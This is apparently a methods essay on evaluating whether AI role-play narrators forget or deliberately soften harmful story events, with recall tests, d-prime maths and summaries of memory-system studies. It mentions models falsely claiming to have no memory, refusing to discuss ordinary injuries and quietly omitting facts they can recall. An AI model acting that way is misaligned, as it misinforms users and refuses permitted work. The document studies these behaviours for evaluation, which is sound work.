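The question has to take the model out of the story without telling it what the tester is looking for. For example:

> Let's pause the story here. Please answer this question as yourself, not as Mara or any other character, and don't continue the scene. What injuries does Mara have at this point in the story? If she has none, just say so.

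The wording specifies who should answer, asks about the present state of the story, and allows "none" as a reply. It doesn't mention memory, testing or consistency, because doing so might prompt the model to search the text more carefully than it does when narrating. It also avoids accusations such as "Why did you ignore Mara's broken arm?", which supplies the answer and invites an excuse. The tester can hide the purpose further by asking for Mara's injuries, possessions and debts in one list, though a longer list gives the model more chances to leave something out.

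Jia and colleagues used a much blunter prompt in MemReal-Bench. They told the model that it was an answering assistant for a memory evaluation and must not role-play, and they encouraged it to piece answers together from scattered items. That ends the role-play. But for in-story replies they asked only for a natural response in character, so the extra encouragement could explain some of the gap between recall and use in their results.

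Sometimes the model will answer as Mara anyway. The tester should record that as a failed measurement and try a firmer wording in a new branch. The model may also say it has no memory of the earlier conversation, and the tester should treat that reply with caution because it can be false.

Small changes in wording can also shift the answers to yes/no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts that offered two neutral options, such as "valid" or "void", and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, the number of answers on the "no" side rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also leaned towards "no" when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant the opposite. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

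Questions about shared history can produce the opposite bias. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked assistants about plausible but false versions of things users had told them. On a scale where 100 means the assistant always resisted the false version, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 with no memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four memory systems. Perhaps the systems retrieved something similar enough to make the false version believable. The models in both studies are dated, and a newer one might be biased in either direction, so a tester has to measure the bias of the particular narrator being tested.

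### Invented events and runs without the event

Asking about events that never happened can measure a model's bias towards answering yes. *eMEM* (2026), a paper on a memory system for robots, used equal numbers of yes/no questions about objects the robot had seen and objects that were absent. Without the absent objects, according to the paper, such a test "collapses into a test of yes-bias". After a simulated year, the system still recognised the objects it had seen, but it also claimed to have seen about 15.5% of the absent ones.

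Some of those errors were near-synonyms, such as "key chain" for "keys". A sprained wrist is similarly a poor choice of invented event, because a model that answers yes to "Did Mara sprain her wrist?" may just be counting the fracture as a sprain.

Invented events also have to be believable. A question about a shark bite is too easy to reject, but "Did Mara lose her lantern in the river?" describes something that could have happened in this story. Events that recombine real parts of the story, such as "Did the ferryman break his arm?", are even harder to reject. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of false pairings of objects and places when each object and place appeared in only one true pairing, and 52.5% when each appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the true pairings in both cases. By turn 60 Mara will have taken part in dozens of events, so a narrator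 may well confuse what happened to her with what happened to someone else.

The tester can conveniently take invented events from another story in the same test. If Mara breaks her forearm in one version and loses her lantern in the other, the tester can ask about both events in both versions. The right answer to each question is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, which rules out the possibility that the invented events were easier to judge. For open questions, the equivalent check is to count the injuries that the model lists but Mara never suffered.

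The tester should also ask the questions to a copy of the model that has the opening instructions but none of the 59 turns. The models that Feng and colleagues tested this way passed under 3% of the recall questions. A much higher pass rate would mean that the question or the character sheet reveals the answer.

A stricter version keeps all 59 turns but rewrites turn 12 so that Mara lands safely. If the model still reports a broken forearm, it is probably drawing on a later turn that mentions the injury, such as one where she adjusts a sling. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, makes similar comparisons by asking about the same fact when the evidence for it is present, missing or contradicted.

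### Correcting for guessing

Suppose the model answers yes to 90 of 100 questions about true events and to 20 of 100 questions about invented ones. Its hit rate, $H$, is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate, $F$, is 0.20.

The simplest correction, which Georgiou and colleagues used for their readers, treats memory as all or nothing. If the model has the event, it says yes. If it has lost the event, it guesses yes as often as it does for an invented one, which is why the invented events have to be believable. With $r$ as the share of true events that the model really has,

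$$H = r + (1 - r)F, \qquad r = \frac{H - F}{1 - F} = \frac{0.90 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} = 0.875$$

The model recalled about 87.5 of the 100 events. It guessed yes for a fifth of the other 12.5, which adds 2.5 and brings the total to 90 yes answers.

The other common measure, d-prime, comes from signal detection theory and allows memories to be weak or strong. It assumes that every event in a question produces some amount of evidence that it happened. For true and invented events alike, the evidence varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the curve for true events sits higher by $d'$. The model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, $c$. In the form given in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026),

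$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad P(\text{yes} \mid \text{invented}) = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) = 1.28 - (-0.84) = 2.12$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right] = -0.22$$

A d-prime of 0 would mean the model can't distinguish true events from invented ones. Here the average true event has about two standard deviations more evidence behind it than the average invented one. The negative threshold means the model is slightly biased towards answering yes. With 100 questions of each kind, the 95% range for d-prime is about 1.7 to 2.6, so small differences between narrators may be due to chance.

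The two measures can lead to different conclusions. A second model that says yes to 80 true events and 10 invented ones also has a d-prime of 2.12, but its corrected rate is only 0.78. It separates true from invented events as well as the first model but is more reluctant to say yes, and under the guessing correction that reluctance counts as forgetting. D-prime is therefore fairer for comparing narrators. The corrected rate is more useful for estimating how many events the model had available, although it can't identify which yes answers were guesses.

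If the model recognises every true event, $\Phi^{-1}(H)$ is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5/101, or 0.995. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) needed this correction because every model it tested had a perfect hit rate. The differences in d-prime between those models therefore came entirely from false alarms. A tester whose narrator affirms every planted event needs harder questions to measure differences in recall.

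D-prime also assumes that the two curves have equal spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured three small models' confidence in their answers to factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. This is a reason to report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside d-prime, although the study didn't test recall of a story.

### Why not ask the characters?

Asking Mara "how's your arm?" would feel more natural and keep everyone in the story, but a character's answer can mislead. The ferryman might mislead someone about the boat, Mara may be too proud to admit that her arm hurts, and a companion who joined at turn 30 may never have heard about the fall.

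An in-character denial is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) point out that a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 denies knowing about DNA. They trained models to play historical figures and used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate which statements the model treated as true. Ordinary training on a persona changed what the models said but barely changed the probe's estimates. They acknowledge that the probe may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

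Models also make the opposite mistake of letting characters reveal things they can't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with 480 short scenes. In one, Alex says that a glove is in the church, and the scene information marks the remark as inaudible to Mira. When a companion asked Mira what she had learned, Qwen3.5-9B had her report hearing that the glove was in the church. The same model correctly answered no when asked separately, out of character, whether Mira had heard the remark.

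Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, so the glove in the church becomes a broom in the stairwell. The net leak is the share of replies that name the fact from their own scene minus the share that name the twin's fact, which cancels out lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, the net leak was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear.

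Misreading the scene explains little of the leak. In the language scenes, ten of the 11 models were right at least 87% of the time when asked out of character whether the character could understand. The leak was still 68.4 points in the scenes where a model answered this correctly. For inaudible speech, misreading played a larger part in two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, which answered the out-of-character question correctly in only 34% and 54% of scenes.

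The strongest proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26.0 points when the scene information only listed the languages the character knew. Low leakage could also depend on formatting. In a second set of scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, character sheet, layout and question together.

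These scenes are short and each contains one hidden fact, so they can't show how models handle characters' knowledge over 60 turns. But in a smaller test with four models, the leak was still between 51 and 71 points after four unrelated exchanges.

In the paired test, an in-character answer can show that the model remembers a detail, but not that it has forgotten one. If a stranger at an inn mentions Mara's broken forearm, the model evidently has the information, even though the stranger shouldn't. If the stranger doesn't mention it, the tester can't tell whether the model has forgotten it.

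The recall question should ask for a fact about the story, never for something a character would say. Telling the model to think as the author isn't enough. When Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they still leaked 76 and 81 points in the two conditions, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play.

### What to hold constant

The rope branch and the recall branch should differ only in their last message. Otherwise, a difference in their results may come from something else in how the tester ran them.

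Both branches need the same model version and settings. Because providers update their services, the tester should run the branches close together in time. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak fell from 26.0 points to 3.0 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high. If the recall branch gets more reasoning than the rope branch, the model may appear to ignore a fact that it would have used with equal effort. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, should also match, because Cacioli found that raising it changed both the models' thresholds and how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

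Jia and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for both recall answers and in-story replies, which removes most of the randomness, but players rarely use that setting. At a normal temperature, the tester should run each branch several times and compare rates, because the recall answer and the scene are sampled separately. If the fracture appears in nine of ten recall answers but only two of ten scenes, there is a clear gap, which one run of each could easily miss.

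The recall question and the in-story test also have to use the same visible text, including the opening instructions and the layout. In one of Zhang's experiments, changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma-4-31B's leak from 0 to 62 points. MemReal-Bench falls short here because it supplied up to ten recent turns of dialogue for in-story replies but none for recall questions. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues set a better example by adding each recall question to the same dialogue they used for the behavioural test.

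The memory system is the hardest part to hold constant, because many systems choose what to retrieve by comparing stored text with the latest message. "What injuries does Mara have?" will probably bring back the fracture, but "I take hold of the rope and try to climb" may not. The model would then pass the recall question and fail the scene, which would look like softening even though turn 12 was missing from its context when it wrote the scene.

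Results from *TriggerBench* suggest this risk is real. In three of its five task types, over 94% of the situations that called for a reminder shared no content words with the fact the assistant had to remember. GPT-4.1 got 60.0% of all cases right with the whole dialogue in view, but only 51.6% when a standard retrieval system chose which past turns it saw. One memory system that kept important facts permanently in view scored 62.3%, slightly better than the full dialogue.

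To deal with this, the tester can log what the memory system retrieves for the rope message and put exactly that text into the recall branch, with retrieval switched off. The answer then shows whether the narrator had the fracture available when it wrote the scene. A second recall branch, with retrieval working normally, shows whether the system as a whole still has the fracture stored. If the model fails in the first branch and passes in the second, the memory system had kept the fracture but didn't supply it for the climb.

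## When the model cannot recall the event

If the model can't report that Mara broke her forearm, the simple explanation is that it has forgotten. That explanation is safest when the fracture isn't in the text the model was working from, which the tester can check directly.

### Checking what the model could read

Role-play chats can fill a model's context window quickly. JanitorAI's help page *Chat Memory & Context Management*, last updated in July 2025, lists a context window of around 8,000 to 9,000 tokens, or six to seven thousand words, for the character-chat platform's own model.

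Only part of the context window holds the story. According to AI Dungeon's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?*, required sections such as the instructions and the running summary come first. About half of the remaining space goes to the story text, starting with the latest action and working backwards. The rest goes to retrieved memories and notes about the story's world. If the window is 8,000 tokens and the required sections take 2,000, the story text gets about 3,000 tokens, or 20 turns at 150 tokens each. At turn 60, the window contains turns 41 to 60 word for word, and turn 12 can appear only in a summary or a retrieved memory.

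The tester should save the exact text sent to the model with the recall question and search it for the fracture and for traces such as a splint. If neither appears, a failed answer means forgetting. Testers who run their own setup can log each request, and AI Dungeon's Context Viewer shows which memories the game has stored and which it used.

AI Dungeon may store a summary that mentions the fracture without sending it to the model, so checking the stored summary isn't enough. When the required sections exceed 70% of the window, AI Dungeon trims them in order of priority, and the summary has the lowest priority of those it can trim. AI Dungeon's *All About the Memory System* warns that the summary feature may also remove story text it has already covered, so recent turns can be missing too. The same page tells players to correct the summary by hand if they change something early in the story.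 If a tester plants the fracture by editing turn 12 after AI Dungeon has summarised that turn, the summary may never have contained the fracture.

A model that has lost the event may give a wrong answer instead of reporting that the information is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude compressed 2,000 pharmacology facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then answered questions on 20 of them. It got 40% right and reported that the information was missing for the other 60%. But *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a summary kept an outdated conclusion without the rule behind it, GPT-4o-mini repeated the wrong answer in up to 39% of trials. With an empty memory, it always declined to answer. In a role-play, "Mara has no injuries" can therefore be a sign of forgetting, just as "I don't know" can.

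### When the event is in the text but the answer fails

Even if the fracture is in the text, the model may be unable to find it, which also counts as forgetting. But the question may have failed instead. The table lists four ways a question can fail, with a follow-up for each to run in a new branch.

| Reply | Possible reason | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no memory of earlier conversations." | The model is giving a stock answer about how it works | Ask about "the story text above", or name the section that holds the memory |
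| "I'm fine," says Mara. | The model is still playing the character | Tell it to pause the role-play, then ask again |
| "I can't discuss graphic injuries." | The wording or the scene led it to refuse | Ask which of Mara's hands can hold a rope |
| "She has a knife and a lantern." | It misread the question | Ask only about injuries, in different words |

The stock answer that the model has no memory is false here because the story is in the prompt, though it is often true elsewhere, since many models keep nothing between conversations. In AI Dungeon, the retrieved memories appear under the heading "Memories", so the tester can ask the model what that section contains about Mara.

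To stop a model answering in character, marking the question as a system instruction isn't enough by itself, as JanitorAI warns.

A refusal is more likely after a torture scene than after a broken arm. Asking which hand the character can use avoids the violence but still tests whether the model recalls the injury. The tester can also ask about something harmless from the same turn, such as the weather at the bridge. If the model answers that question but refuses to discuss the injury, it can evidently read turn 12, and the tester should record a refusal rather than forgetting.

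A wrong answer can also come from how the task is framed. *Long-Lived Characters, Local Inference* (2026) describes a game character, Lin Qingyao, whose memory included a man called Yin Xu picking up her scattered notebook pages. When the prompt asked for her feelings, the model wrote that she had picked them up herself. With the same memory, the model got this right when given a general instruction to first work out what had happened and then explain her feelings. This is a single case, and a similar change did not fix another error, about a location.

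If rewording doesn't help, the tester can show the model turn 12 alone and ask the same question. If the model still fails, it either has a problem with the question or is refusing to answer, because there is no long text to search. If it answers correctly from turn 12 alone but fails with all 59 turns, it probably can't find the fracture in the longer text, and forgetting is the right diagnosis.

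Systems that save time by reusing the model's earlier internal computations are an exception. In the same game, a character had collected three herbs and given one away. The model correctly counted two left when it processed the records from scratch, but only one when it reused computations that the system had updated in place. The text was identical in both cases, so a tester using such a system should repeat the recall question with everything recomputed.

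### How a summary loses the fracture

*MemFail* (2026) divides a memory system's work into summarising the conversation, storing the result, and retrieving it later. A failure at any of these steps can keep the fracture from reaching the model. The summary may record only that Mara crossed the bridge, a later entry may overwrite the one about her arm, or the system may keep the right entry but never retrieve it.

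Summaries are especially risky because the system writes them before anyone knows what the story will need. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses the limit as

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X)$$

where $X$ is the original text, $Z$ is the summary, $A$ is the answer to some future question, and $I$ measures how much one tells us about the other. A summary can't contain more information about Mara's arm than the transcript did. If the only surviving line is "Mara crossed the bridge", no recall question can recover the fracture from it.

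Summaries are especially likely to lose dull but important details. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, a small model summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which an unremarkable rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a sum of money. As the space for the summary shrank, the model kept names, places and chatter but dropped the rule. A summary of turn 12 might likewise keep the dramatic fall but omit that Mara can't grip with her left hand for eight weeks. The model would then recall the accident but not the injury that should keep her off the rope.

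### Facts that change as the model rewrites them

Memory systems often rewrite their summaries. AI Dungeon updates its story summary every 15 actions, phases out details that seem less important, and compresses the whole summary if it gets too long. By turn 60, the description of the fracture may have gone through three or four versions.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, show how such rewriting can create contradictions. In one of their methods, a model writes a novel chapter by chapter and rewrites a summary after each one. It writes the next chapter from that summary and an outline, without the earlier text. In one story, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3. The summary later describes it as humming and as never having sung for the hero, and in chapter 8 the stone sings "for the first time" since an earlier event. The summary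 was 2,644 words long by then, so Wan and Chen blame repeated paraphrasing rather than lack of space. In another story, a character's birthday changes from March 14 to October 17, even though birth dates determine who can safely approach a videotape.

One alternative is to keep separate entries for characters, past events and unfinished plot threads. In stories of 100,000 words, this reduced contradictions from 11.8 to 7.2 per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 9.4 to 7.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The exact rates are uncertain because the model used to count contradictions also flagged them in 25% of control passages that contained none.

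A separate record can also make a mistake permanent. In a third story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in chapter 4. The model saved the new name, and later chapters used it. Similarly, if a record wrongly lists Mara's injury as a sprained wrist, every later scene may repeat the error. The tester therefore has to compare stored entries with the transcript as well as with each other.

Drift can be common when memories are rewritten repeatedly. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checked whether the timing in rewritten memories had changed and whether they still correctly described an event as planned, uncertain or completed. With a Gemma model, timing errors rose from 8.4% of memories when first written to 69.7% by the fourth round, and status errors rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With a Qwen model, both rates exceeded 90% by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so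 rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

Changes in status are a particular problem for promises, which can be misrecorded as kept. If "Mara promised to return the boat" becomes "Mara returned the boat", the ferryman has no reason to be angry. The model will answer the recall question confidently but wrongly, and playing the ferryman as friendly will be consistent with the memory it received. The tester should count this as a corrupted memory and should not infer softening from one such change, since details like birthdays and bishops' names can also change.

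To check whether rewriting caused the loss, the tester can have the same model summarise the full transcript in one pass. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote notes on them together, but when it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. The same comparison works for stories, though the study used puzzle notes. If the fracture appears in the one-pass summary but not in the running one, repeated rewriting probably removed it.

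### Testing whether harmful events disappear more often

The model that writes the summary can see turn 12. If it drops harmful events more often than equally memorable and relevant harmless ones, it is softening the story as it writes the summary. If the summary omits the fracture, the narrator has no record of it by turn 60, so the paired test will indicate forgetting.

To detect this, the tester can plant one event in each of 80 stories, half of them harmful and half matched harmless, and save every version of the summary. Suppose the number of events that survive with their lasting effects is as follows:

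| Summary version | Harmful events kept, of 40 | Harmless events kept, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 36 |
| Second | 25 | 33 |
| Third | 20 | 30 |

By the third version, half of the harmful events (20) and a quarter of the harmless ones are missing. If harmful events had disappeared at the harmless rate, only 10 would be missing. The other 10 are evidence of softening, although the paired test would count all 20 as forgotten. Because the samples are small, the 95% range for the 25-point gap runs from roughly 5 to 45 points, so a real test would need more stories to estimate the size of the gap.

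Each event should be in a separate story because a summary may keep or drop all the events in a story together. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), ten facts appeared together in one file. Of 246 later summaries, 55 contained all ten and 191 contained none. Eighty events from eight stories might therefore provide little more evidence than eight events from separate stories.

The tester should read the summaries for meaning rather than search for the word "fracture". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that counted a caveat as lost when "(unconfirmed)" became "pending confirmation". "Her splinted arm still won't bear weight" keeps the injury and its effect, but "Mara hurt her arm" makes the injury milder. The tester should count milder versions separately from summaries that leave the injury out.

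It also helps to save every version, because the pattern of loss is hard to predict. If 95% of harmless events and 90% of harmful ones survived each rewrite, ten rewrites would leave 60% and 35%. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because each mistake influences the next version. But in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a news article along a chain of 100 messages, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. About nine of the original 26 details remained, and that number then stayed fairly stable.

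If the gap is real, the tester still has to find out which model caused it. AI Dungeon uses a model trained to summarise stories, which may not be the one narrating. Retrieval can also be selective, but it doesn't have to be. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *Generative Agents*, an early simulation of characters with memories, gave criticism and praise the same priority if they were equally recent, relevant and important. The importance scores could still introduce a bias.

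### Whether summaries change the tone

No published study appears to have made this count for role-play, but several have measured how summaries change a text's tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,331 summaries from three web browsers. On average, 34.8% of negative articles received a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of neutral articles received a more negative one. Summaries reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 2.3% of those that didn't. The figures for fear were much closer, at 21.2% and 11.7%.

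This looks more like a general flattening of tone than kindness. The summaries also toned down 34.9% of articles favourable to Democrats and 41.2% of those favourable to Republicans. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) found that training two small, older models on human preferences reduced the variation in their summaries' sentiment by 30–40%, while mostly preserving the facts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which also tested older models, found that the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. Some evidence even suggests that bad news can survive better. In Acerbi and Stubbersfield's 2023 retelling experiments, which influenced *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), a model favoured threat-related information, as people do.

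A neutral summary loses more of the ferryman's reaction than of Mara's fracture. "Mara broke her left forearm" is enough to keep her off the rope, even if the summary omits her screaming. But if "the ferryman swore never to carry her again" becomes "the ferryman was disappointed", the summary no longer records that he will refuse her passage. Memory systems seem to handle emotional information poorly, since every one that *MemEmo* (2026) tested on emotional reasoning and tracking scored below 45% overall. The recall question should therefore ask both what Mara did and how the ferryman reacted. *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) points out that different events can produce the same emotion, so a model may retain that he is angry but not why.

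The model can also soften an event when it writes the reply, even if the summary recorded the event accurately. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed an anxious post about a career change through 100 messages between models, and 96% of the final versions still read mainly as anxious. When they asked the model to rewrite those versions for a human reader, the share fell to 27%, and 55% became mainly hopeful. So a friendly ferryman at turn 60 doesn't prove that the summary left out his fury.

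## How often models recall a fact and still leave it out

Four 2026 studies found that models often left out facts they could recall, even when there was no evident reason to soften anything. These facts included a pollen allergy, a music recommendation and a cello in the trunk of a taxi. So if a model correctly reports at turn 59 that Mara broke her left forearm and can't grip with that hand, but has her climb with both hands in the rope branch, it isn't necessarily softening the story.

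These studies tested assistants and companion characters rather than game narrators, so their percentages don't predict how often a narrator will leave out Mara's fracture. They do show that models leave out recalled facts often enough that an omission alone doesn't prove softening.

### Omitting facts that are in plain view

Feng and colleagues ran the largest of the paired tests. They wrote chat histories for 50 invented users, each about 30,000 tokens long and containing 20 facts to test, for a total of 1,000 facts. Each system answered a direct question about each fact ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and, in a separate session, responded to a request that the fact should have influenced. Four of the 16 systems were models that read the whole history, and the other 12 combined GPT-4o-mini with a retrieval or memory system.

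Mara's fracture most closely matches the condition in which the user states the fact outright. In that condition, GPT-4o answered 99.0% of the questions correctly but took the fact into account in only 37.7% of the requests. Of the facts they recalled, GPT-4o-mini used about 20%, GPT-4o 38%, Gemini 3.1 Flash 72% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82%. When Feng and colleagues averaged over facts that users stated, mentioned in passing or only implied, even Claude used only two-thirds of what it recalled.

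The form of a fact can also affect whether the model uses it. Mem0, a memory system that extracts short statements from a conversation, raised GPT-4o-mini's average use rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. The line "Mara's left forearm is broken" may therefore influence the rope scene more than the original paragraph about the fall would.

Claude recalled 49% of the facts mentioned in passing, compared with 80% of the facts that users only implied while discussing a closely related topic. If Mara makes her promise to the ferryman in half a sentence while haggling over the fare, the model may well fail the recall question too.

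Some of the successes were probably luck. One memory system, Zep, recalled only 2.3% of the facts mentioned in passing, yet its replies passed 10.8% of the matching requests. Either the replies happened to suit the user or the judge passed replies it should have failed. If about one reply in ten passes this way, GPT-4o-mini's 20% use rate is not far above chance.

On average, the systems used health and emotional facts least, although they recalled emotional facts better than any other kind. This looks like softening at first. The table gives the use rates for facts that users stated outright.

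| Kind of fact | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10.1% | 58.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Emotional difficulties | 13.6% | 44.7% | 51.0% | 74.7% |
| Neutral interests | 26.2% | 74.6% | 65.2% | 77.7% |

GPT-4o-mini used health facts much less often than neutral ones, with or without Mem0, but Gemini and Claude used them more often. The paper describes health as the weakest category across all systems, but its results for Gemini and Claude contradict this. A general reluctance to mention illness doesn't explain this pattern well. Feng and colleagues suggest that health facts require more reasoning, since choosing a better picnic spot for someone with a pollen allergy is harder than recommending a user's favourite cuisine. That would explain why the stronger models do better, but the categories differ in too many ways to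 settle the question.

Sumida and colleagues found a wider gap in real conversations. For four months, 40 people wrote to Luke, a diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini. From 1,872 sessions, the researchers collected 72 moments when a user referred back to an earlier conversation, and wrote 316 questions about the facts behind those references. With every earlier turn in its context, the model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, but its ordinary replies contained only 7.9% of the same facts.

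One user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. When asked directly, the model named Bruno Mars, Ryuichi Sakamoto and three other musicians. In conversation, its reply expressed hope that the music would bring "some calm and comfort" but named no musicians. Avoiding harm doesn't explain why it left out Bruno Mars.

Newer models had a similar gap. GPT-5.5 answered 82.9% of the questions and used 13.6% of the facts in its replies, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72.3% and used 7.6%.

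These figures exaggerate the problem, because Luke's instructions called for replies of one or two sentences, while the researchers wrote three to five factual questions about each moment. A reply that mentioned only Sakamoto would have been good but would have missed most of the facts. A looser measure counted any reply that showed some memory of the topic. Even though the user had just brought the subject up, GPT-4.1-mini met this standard 22.2% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.0% and GPT-5.5 52.1%.

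The failures included inventions as well as omissions. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 72 replies, 39% were generic, 26% recalled only the gist and 24% invented details. A tester should count inventions separately in role-play, because a narrator that gives Mara a limp instead of a broken arm isn't sparing her an injury.

MemReal-Bench, by Jia and colleagues, is the closest of the four studies to fiction because it tests conversations with fictional characters. It has 511 direct questions and 310 situations in which a character's reply should reflect something from the shared past. In one condition, the researchers put the relevant memory in the prompt, so storage and retrieval couldn't fail. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 96.67% of the questions correctly but used the memory in only 50.65% of the situations.

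Those two percentages cover different items, since only 176 of the situations had matching questions. When the model answered every matching question correctly, it used the memory 55.6% of the time, which is the better estimate of how often it uses a memory. Luck explains only a small part of that 55.6%, because the model passed just 8.7% of the situations when it had no memory.

Results varied with the kind of memory. The model respected the story world's established rules and facts in 21 of 33 situations and the history of a relationship in 20 of 47. It tailored its reply to the user's known preferences in only 7 of 35. The ferryman's refusal to carry Mara depends on their history, so it is most like the relationship items, where the model failed more than half the time even with the memory available. However, the samples are small and include pleasant memories as well as unpleasant ones.

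Better recall doesn't guarantee better use, either. MindMem, the memory system Jia and colleagues built, answered fewer questions correctly (82.58%) than the model given the right memory, but did better in the situations (59.03%). Along with the memories, MindMem gave the model a short interpretation of what the situation required.

### Longer conversations and stronger models

In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether assistants bring up an earlier detail when it becomes relevant. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then writes that they have arrived. A good assistant reminds them about the cello. The matching recall question asks where the cello is.

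GPT-4o answered the recall questions correctly about 98% of the time, even with 100,000 tokens of conversation. The rate at which it gave reminders unprompted fell from above 90% to below 40% as conversations grew to that length. The figure above 90% seems to come from a stripped-down version of the conversation with only the two relevant exchanges. In ordinary dialogues of about 2,500 tokens, the rate was 62.9%. At 150 tokens a turn, Mara's story reaches 9,000 tokens by turn 60, so a model could start leaving out facts it can recall well before a story outgrows the context window.

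Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did better, but their scores could still fall sharply. A reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% in the shortest conversations to 44% in the longest. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting fell only from 98.2% in the ordinary dialogues to 92.6% at 40,000 tokens.

The table shows results for the ordinary dialogues. In the middle column, the user's last message also asks for something else. In the last column, the conversation has already removed the risk, so the assistant should stay silent.

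| Model | Reminds when needed | Reminds despite another request | Silent when the risk is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

The middle column is the most relevant to role-play because players nearly always ask for something in their messages. "I take hold of the rope and try to climb" is a request to narrate a climb, and the narrator has to do that while taking the arm into account. An additional request cut GPT-4o's rate by about two-thirds.

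The false alarms in the last column suggest that some models remind people too readily. We can check this with d-prime, the measure used earlier to separate real recall from a bias towards answering yes. If we count unnecessary reminders as false alarms, d-prime is about 1.3 for GPT-4o, 1.1 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and 1.9 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. So GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave more reminders than GPT-4o but was no better at telling when one was needed, while reasoning seems to have made it better at this. These figures are rough because only three of the five kinds of task had a version in which the assistant should stay silent.

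The length and content of what happens between the event and the scene also matter. Zhang and colleagues had the Qwen3 reasoning model solve a competition maths problem before it was due to give a reminder. It gave the reminder about 76% of the time after short solutions, but only about 40% after the longest ones. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 47.1% of the time after solving the problem correctly and 37.8% after getting it wrong. They take this as a sign that harder problems leave less capacity for anything else. If the same happens in fiction, a complicated battle at turn 55 could make the narrator more likely to leave out the fracture at turn 60, even if it is just as willing to hurt Mara.

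### Why a question finds what a scene misses

Unlike the question "What injuries does Mara have?", the rope scene doesn't prompt the model to look for injuries. To get the scene right, the model has to recognize that climbing takes two good hands and connect that with an injury from 48 turns earlier, while also writing an entertaining paragraph.

Psychologists have long distinguished between lacking a memory and being unable to retrieve it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had people learn lists of words grouped into categories. People who saw the category names at the test recalled more words than people who didn't. The extra words must have been in memory already, so Tulving and Pearlstone called them available but not accessible without the right cue.

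The comparison with a language model is loose, because the model processes the text containing the fracture every time it replies. But it suggests a possibility that the simple reading leaves out. The fracture may be available when the model answers the recall question but not accessible during the rope scene. This would differ from forgetting, because the model can report the event, and from softening, because the model would be omitting it for a reason unrelated to the harm.

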